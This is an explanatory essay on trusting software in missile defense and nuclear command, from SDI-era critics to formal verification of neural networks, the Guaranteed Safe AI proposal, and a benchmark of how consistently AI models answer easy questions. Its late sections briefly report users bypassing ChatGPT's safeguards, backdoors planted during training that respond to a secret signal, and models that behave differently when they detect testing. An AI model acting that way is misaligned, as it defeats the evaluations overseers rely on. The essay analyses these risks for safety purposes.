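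Official statements about the tests give little basis for judging the software. Guetlein called the first two tests very promising but released few details. Such tests can show that a sensor in one place can direct a weapon in another, but not how the network would perform against hundreds of missiles and unfamiliar decoys while parts of it were under attack. The Missile Defense Agency's record adds to the doubt, since GAO reported in 2023, before Golden Dome existed, that the agency had missed its annual testing goals.

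Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year, but they depend on money for fiscal 2027. In August 2026 Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November Senate appropriators cut the $17 billion request in a draft bill. Their committee thought the program's success was at risk because it relied on a separate budget package (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The same week Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with money from 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

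## The same arguments applied to AI systems

More than 30 years after he left the SDI panel, David Parnas was still warning about programs that people could not trust, this time in artificial intelligence. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2017) worried that AI methods produce devices that are "untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous", not that machines would make people superfluous. As in his 1985 essay on AI, he mainly objected to heuristics, or rules of thumb. He argued that people can use such rules safely because most of them ignore a rule that tells them to do something stupid, while a computer follows it anyway.

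Parnas's examples came from his student days and early career. Around 1964 a graduate student named Robert Dupchak built a box that played penny matching, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. The box only remembered its opponent's moves and assumed that the patterns would repeat, so anyone who knew this could beat it. Parnas and his friends didn't know, and they lost so consistently that they thought the box must be very intelligent. A few years later Parnas examined a thesis about a program that answered questions about drawings. The program worked when its author demonstrated it, but Parnas made it fail repeatedly. The thesis supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users".

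Parnas accepted heuristics for choosing among acceptable answers, or for speeding up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. In a talk in Montreal, Parnas (2018) made it a commandment to use heuristics only when the result will be correct even if the heuristic choices are not. The rule allows a program to guess which road to try first if it goes on to compare every route, but not to guess whether a hot object is a missile.

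Parnas wrote in the article that neural networks could perform simple tasks and that conventional programs were generally more efficient, which the AI models of 2026 have refuted. His argument about trust still holds, because a program can solve very hard problems even though nobody can predict when it will fail. When a reader proposed an equation for estimating the risk of AI, Parnas replied in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks* that no formula could reliably estimate the risk of something nobody had defined.

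### Leveson on nuclear command

Nancy Leveson had helped test whether separately written programs fail independently. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she wanted to keep "unassurable technologies like AI" out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. She thought the United States had avoided accidental nuclear explosions because its engineers relied on simple mechanical devices and kept software out of critical functions.

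Leveson said little about AI itself. She stated that nobody could give adequate grounds for trusting it in the foreseeable future, and that people wanted it because it was "sexy". Her evidence concerned complicated systems in general, and the best of it came from missile defense. In 2005 the Missile Defense Agency used her method to look for ways in which the American system might launch an interceptor by mistake. The analysts mapped who or what sends commands to whom, took each command in turn, and asked what could cause it at the wrong moment. The published examples, which disguise the real system, concern the command that makes a launch station ready to fire:

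- The computer sends the command when an operator releases the weapons and at least one target is on the active list. Operators could switch off every rule for removing old targets from the list. If one of them then released the weapons by mistake, the station would get ready to fire with nothing to shoot at.
- Engineers regularly test the system with a simulated interceptor. When a station switched back to live interceptors, the computer learned of the change a moment late, so a test command could reach a live launcher.
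- The commands to enable and disable firing travel over different channels. If the first were delayed, they could arrive in the wrong order, leaving the station ready to fire at a target that officers had already judged friendly.

In the first two cases, every component would have worked as intended. The second closely resembles the false alert of November 1979, when test data reached NORAD's live screens. Proving that each part of a system meets its specification therefore does not show that the whole system is safe. Engineers would also have to prove something about how the parts interact. The analysts found these problems before the system went into service, which is a point in favor of careful analysis, though nobody can know how many they missed.

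### Documented influence and mere resemblance

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, used SDI as a lesson about AI. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he recalled that he and many other computer scientists had argued that SDI would most likely react to a false alarm and start the war it was supposed to prevent. He and some colleagues met British defense scientists working on SDI, who admitted that they agreed. Bundy thought the danger came from machines that are "too dumb". People see a program do one narrow thing brilliantly, assume it is competent at other things, and may then give it authority over weapons. He wanted AI systems to detect when a task was beyond them and warn their users.

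Bundy gave the critics too much credit for the end of SDI, since the collapse of the Soviet Union did far more to end it. He also expected AI systems to remain narrow, which looks doubtful now that a single model can write software, prove theorems and read charts. But people can also expect too much of a system with broad abilities, perhaps more easily than they can of a narrow one.

In his 2017 article, Parnas repeated his old argument about heuristics but did not mention SDI. Jacky was already writing against AI in weapons between 1985 and 1987, so the subject was part of the original dispute. Rebecca Slayton, the historian who compared the campaigns against missile defense, used the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran as a warning about AI. In *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she argued that changing circumstances can make the assumptions built into an intelligent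 machine irrelevant, but she did not mention SDI. Current proposals for proving AI systems safe closely resemble the arguments of the 1980s in places, but that is not evidence that anyone borrowed from them.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy of human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly noted both statements and went further, demanding human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish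 policies to that effect.

The General Assembly adopted this resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. Four of these states had already affirmed human control, so the vote does not mean that they want computers to launch missiles. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". He saw the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook.

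The difference between the Chinese-American and the French-British wording matters because in 1960, 1979 and 1980 people had full control of the decision to launch, but the information they received was wrong. A promise that covers only the decision would still allow AI to detect an apparent attack, estimate how likely it is to be real and list the possible responses. A president with only a few minutes to decide might then be able to do little except agree with the AI.

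AI is already entering these systems. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), Agahi describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Herbert Lin, who wrote about SDI's software in 1985, is more worried. He and Slovic warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for international agreements to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

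During the false alert of June 1980, software that compared the warning with the sensor data within seconds would have given the officers more time. But they distrusted the warning partly because different command posts were seeing different numbers, and an AI system that merged the reports into a single summary might have removed that clue.

### What people can prove about a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and repeats this many times. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the stored numbers, adjusting them until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. The inspectors at Darlington compared each part of the software with its requirements, but inspectors cannot do this for a neural network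 because no one decided what each part was for.

A trained network is still a fixed calculation, so people can prove things about it. Suppose a tiny network receives two measurements, *x* and *y*:

- It calculates *a* = 2*x* − *y* and *b* = *y* − *x*, and replaces either result with zero if it is negative.
- Its score is *a* − 4*b*, and it raises an alarm if the score is above 1.

If *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6, then *a* must be between 1.2 and 1.8. Since *y* is always smaller than *x*, *b* is zero. The score is therefore between 1.2 and 1.8, and the network raises the alarm for every pair of measurements in these ranges. There are infinitely many such pairs, so no series of tests could cover them all.

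This method works less well on larger networks, because it tracks the range of each quantity but not how the quantities are related. If *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1, the ranges alone allow *x* − *x* to be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, although it is always zero. Such errors can build up at each stage until the final range is too wide to be useful. An exact method can split each intermediate result into two cases, one where it is positive and one where it is replaced with zero. But each split can double the total number of cases, so a few hundred splits can make the task impossible.

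Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. They can state precisely that small changes in the measurements should not change the answer, but they can't describe how every possible missile would appear in those measurements. If they could, they might not need to train a network to recognize one.

Engineers can sometimes specify the behavior of a whole system when they can't specify that of a component. Nobody has a formal definition of a correct pedestrian detector, but people can define a collision and require the car to avoid one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such specifications are routine for automatic controllers, such as those that keep a drone inside a safe region. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends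 on facts about the person and the world. One could instead forbid the chatbot to give advice that it "believes" is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and his 16 coauthors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think that tests alone can never justify enough confidence in powerful AI. They propose that an AI system should come with a guarantee made from three parts:

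- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain its designers are about this.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

Each part can be stronger or weaker. The weakest world models are implicit in the training data, and stronger ones are explicit enough for experts to check. The most ambitious would come with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics. The paper rates verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and only levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees.

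The proposal contains the same links as Brian Cantwell Smith's milk-delivery example: a program, a specification, a model and the world. It is also consistent with his main point, because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. In Smith's terms, it would establish relative consistency. The proposal adds a plan under which people would write down the model, inspect it, test it against data and label it with its uncertainties.

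Dalrymple and colleagues' first answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough is that a model can allow for its own errors. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model, and the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the plan will be safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Over 10,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37 percent. The calculation is sound, but it depends on an estimate of the model's error rate. For a self-driving car, the estimate might come from experience on the road, but SDI's designers had no comparable source for Soviet decoys.

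They also argue that an AI system able to threaten humanity would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. They admit that accuracy and intelligibility may conflict, and the system's own model might be impossible for people to inspect.

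Finally, they answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit. McCarthy saw the same advantage in proofs in 1989.

The proposal deals better with Parnas's point that nobody could know how the enemy would behave. The model can include a set of possible behaviors rather than a prediction of what people will do, and the verifier can require the system to be safe under all of them. SDI's designers could have allowed for every decoy that the laws of physics permit. But some of those decoys might look exactly like warheads to every sensor, and then no program could tell them apart and no valid proof would be possible. Learning this before spending the money would have been useful, though it would not have produced a defense.

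One proposal for self-driving cars is software that keeps checking whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a simpler backup when they do not. This works for a car because it can slow down and stop. A reactor also has a safe state, since it can be shut down, but a missile defense does not.

More limited guarantees may be easier to obtain. The paper's examples include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. Even these guarantees depend on the right list of pathogens and on hardware that behaves as expected. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. James Fetzer emphasized this gap between program and machine in 1988. The paper therefore calls for proofs that cover the hardware too, including a guarantee that it reveals tampering.

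### Cheaper programs and proofs

By 1985 Parnas had seen correctness proofs only for programs under 500 lines long. The seL4 kernel, first proved correct in 2009, had about 8,700 lines of C. AI has since made both programs and proofs much easier to produce, and it now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean.

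An AI system that searches for proofs satisfies Parnas's commandment about heuristics. It may guess wrong thousands of times, but a separate program checks each proof and passes only correct ones. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. So people don't have to understand the AI system or read the proof, as long as they trust the checker and agree with the statement the AI system has proved. An AI system that identifies warheads, by contrast, breaks the commandment, because nothing checks its guess before the interceptor flies.

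These advances greatly weaken Parnas's objections about the size of programs and the length of proofs. They also affect his point about automatic programming, which in his view had always meant programming in a more convenient language, because people can now describe what they want in English. But an English description leaves out a great deal, so the AI system has to guess what the user meant. It often guesses well. Someone who asks for two factors of 14 will probably get 2 and 7 instead of the 1 and 14 that Smith's program produced, because the system has learned what people usually want. Smith and his colleagues in CPSR thought the programs of 1985 lacked this kind of common sense.

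Relying on what people usually want can also lead an AI model to wrong answers. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after somebody changed the crucial condition. An enemy who wants to deceive a defense would try to make that sort of change.

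An old program can sometimes serve as the specification for a new one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from C into Rust, along with a proof that the two versions do the same thing. Nobody has to describe the program's purpose, but the proof also guarantees that the new version inherits the old mistakes, so a proved translation of the 1960 radar software would still have reported the moon as a missile attack.

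AI may also help people to write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticize a proposed specification, or to find cases that two versions would treat differently. If a programmer were unsure whether to exclude the number 1 from the factors, the AI could present 1 × 14 as a case to consider. An AI system with some knowledge of astronomy might even have prompted the radar's designers to consider the moon, so that they didn't have to rely on an astronomer happening to read the documents. But SDI's designers could not have learned what was inside a secret Soviet decoy from any amount of general knowledge.

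For many programs, deciding what they should do is becoming harder than writing them or proving them correct. This was already true of missile defense software in 1985, but the software's enormous size made it less obvious.

### The same easy question, sixteen times

A proof can cover every input, but people still rely on tests for most of what AI systems do. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested how consistently the best models answer questions that people find easy, using 544 questions in 136 groups. Each group contains an original question and three close variants, such as counting the coffee mugs in different pictures. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved the original, and they chose questions that had already made at least one model fail.

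Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole group of four questions right, with four attempts at each. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct on a single try (percent) | At least one of 16 tries correct (percent) | All 16 tries correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
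| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

An AI model graded the answers, but when a different company's model checked those marked wrong, it found only about 3 percent arguably right.

The best result also shows how failures cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If every try had instead had an independent 97.8 percent chance of success, the model would have got all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time, and it did much better than that. Letting it try a question four times raised its chance of at least one correct answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent, because another try, like a spare copy of a faulty program, usually repeated the same error. Other models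 were more erratic, and on average about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right.

Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together accounted for 11. This resembles what Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs, but the evidence is weaker because the 18 models came from only three companies and the researchers deliberately looked for questions that cause trouble. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a second company's model will catch the first one's mistakes.

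Because the questions were deliberately chosen to be troublesome, these are also not failure rates for ordinary use. The test was also too small to reveal much about rare failures. Each model gave 3,264 answers. By the formula that Parnas applied to reactor software, even a perfect score would show with 99 percent confidence only that a model failed less than about once in 700 tries, and only if the questions were a random sample of real use.

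A single person also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly. But people and models had trouble with different things. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while about 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. This is encouraging for human supervision, because a person and a model are less likely to make the same mistake than two similar models are. NORAD wanted both satellites and radars for much the same reason. But people typically took about a minute to answer a question about an image, and a Patriot crew may have only seconds.

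Parnas and Bundy both wanted programs to warn users when a problem was beyond the program's abilities. The models gave this warning by declining to answer on only about 4 percent of the questions they got wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 percent of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the doubts were a useful warning.

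### Gaining experience in stages

The case against trusting SDI's software depended on the fact that its first real use would be in a nuclear war. People use most AI systems every day for tasks in which a mistake does little harm. A company can release a model to a few users, correct what goes wrong, and then release it more widely. It can also use the model for harmless tasks before trusting it with dangerous ones. The telephone network became reliable in much this way. Anyone who applies Parnas's argument to AI in general has to account for this kind of experience, which he said SDI would lack.

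The release of the chatbot ChatGPT shows both the value of such experience and its main weakness. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The public found faults that the testers had missed, and the company could respond because those faults did no great harm. A fault that let users do something catastrophic would have become public just as quickly.

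Experience is also most useful when the system stays the same, but AI models change constantly. In the study Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, 16 of the 18 models came out after July 26, when the researchers finished writing their questions. By the time of the evaluation, Google had withdrawn one older model and was sending its users' requests to a successor. Many of these changes are improvements. Claude Fable 5.2 answered all 16 tries correctly in 73.7 percent of groups, up from 49.7 percent for version 5.1. But a good record with one version is only indirect evidence about the next. Correcting errors is also less precise in AI models. The Army's programmers could find the faulty time conversion in the Patriot and replace it, but a neural network has no such line of code, and further training to correct one answer may change others.

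Even a long record with an unchanged system justifies less confidence than people may think. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. By Parnas's formula this is generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the distance. Reaching 99 percent confidence would take about 4.6 million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would change the conditions on the road.

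Enemies deliberately change the conditions a system faces. Slayton describes Igloo White, an American operation in the Vietnam War that dropped sensors into the jungle to detect voices, trucks and the smell of urine. The North Vietnamese could mislead the sensors with empty trucks and animals. An enemy can also save a trick for war, so years of peacetime use would not reveal it. Someone who tampers with a model during its training can similarly hide a fault that appears only in response to a secret signal. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that such a fault can be extremely hard to detect without knowing the signal.

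A trained model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good behavior in tests may not continue afterward.

These limits matter more for some uses than for others. A company that uses AI to answer customers' questions will see most kinds of failure early and can tolerate them. But a billion good answers to customers would be almost no evidence of how the same model would judge a missile warning during a crisis. If engineers put AI into a missile defense such as Golden Dome, they could test it against simulated attacks and perhaps small real ones, and introduce it in stages, with advisory tasks before any control over weapons. But only a nuclear war would show how it behaved against hundreds of real missiles, with decoys that its designers had never seen.
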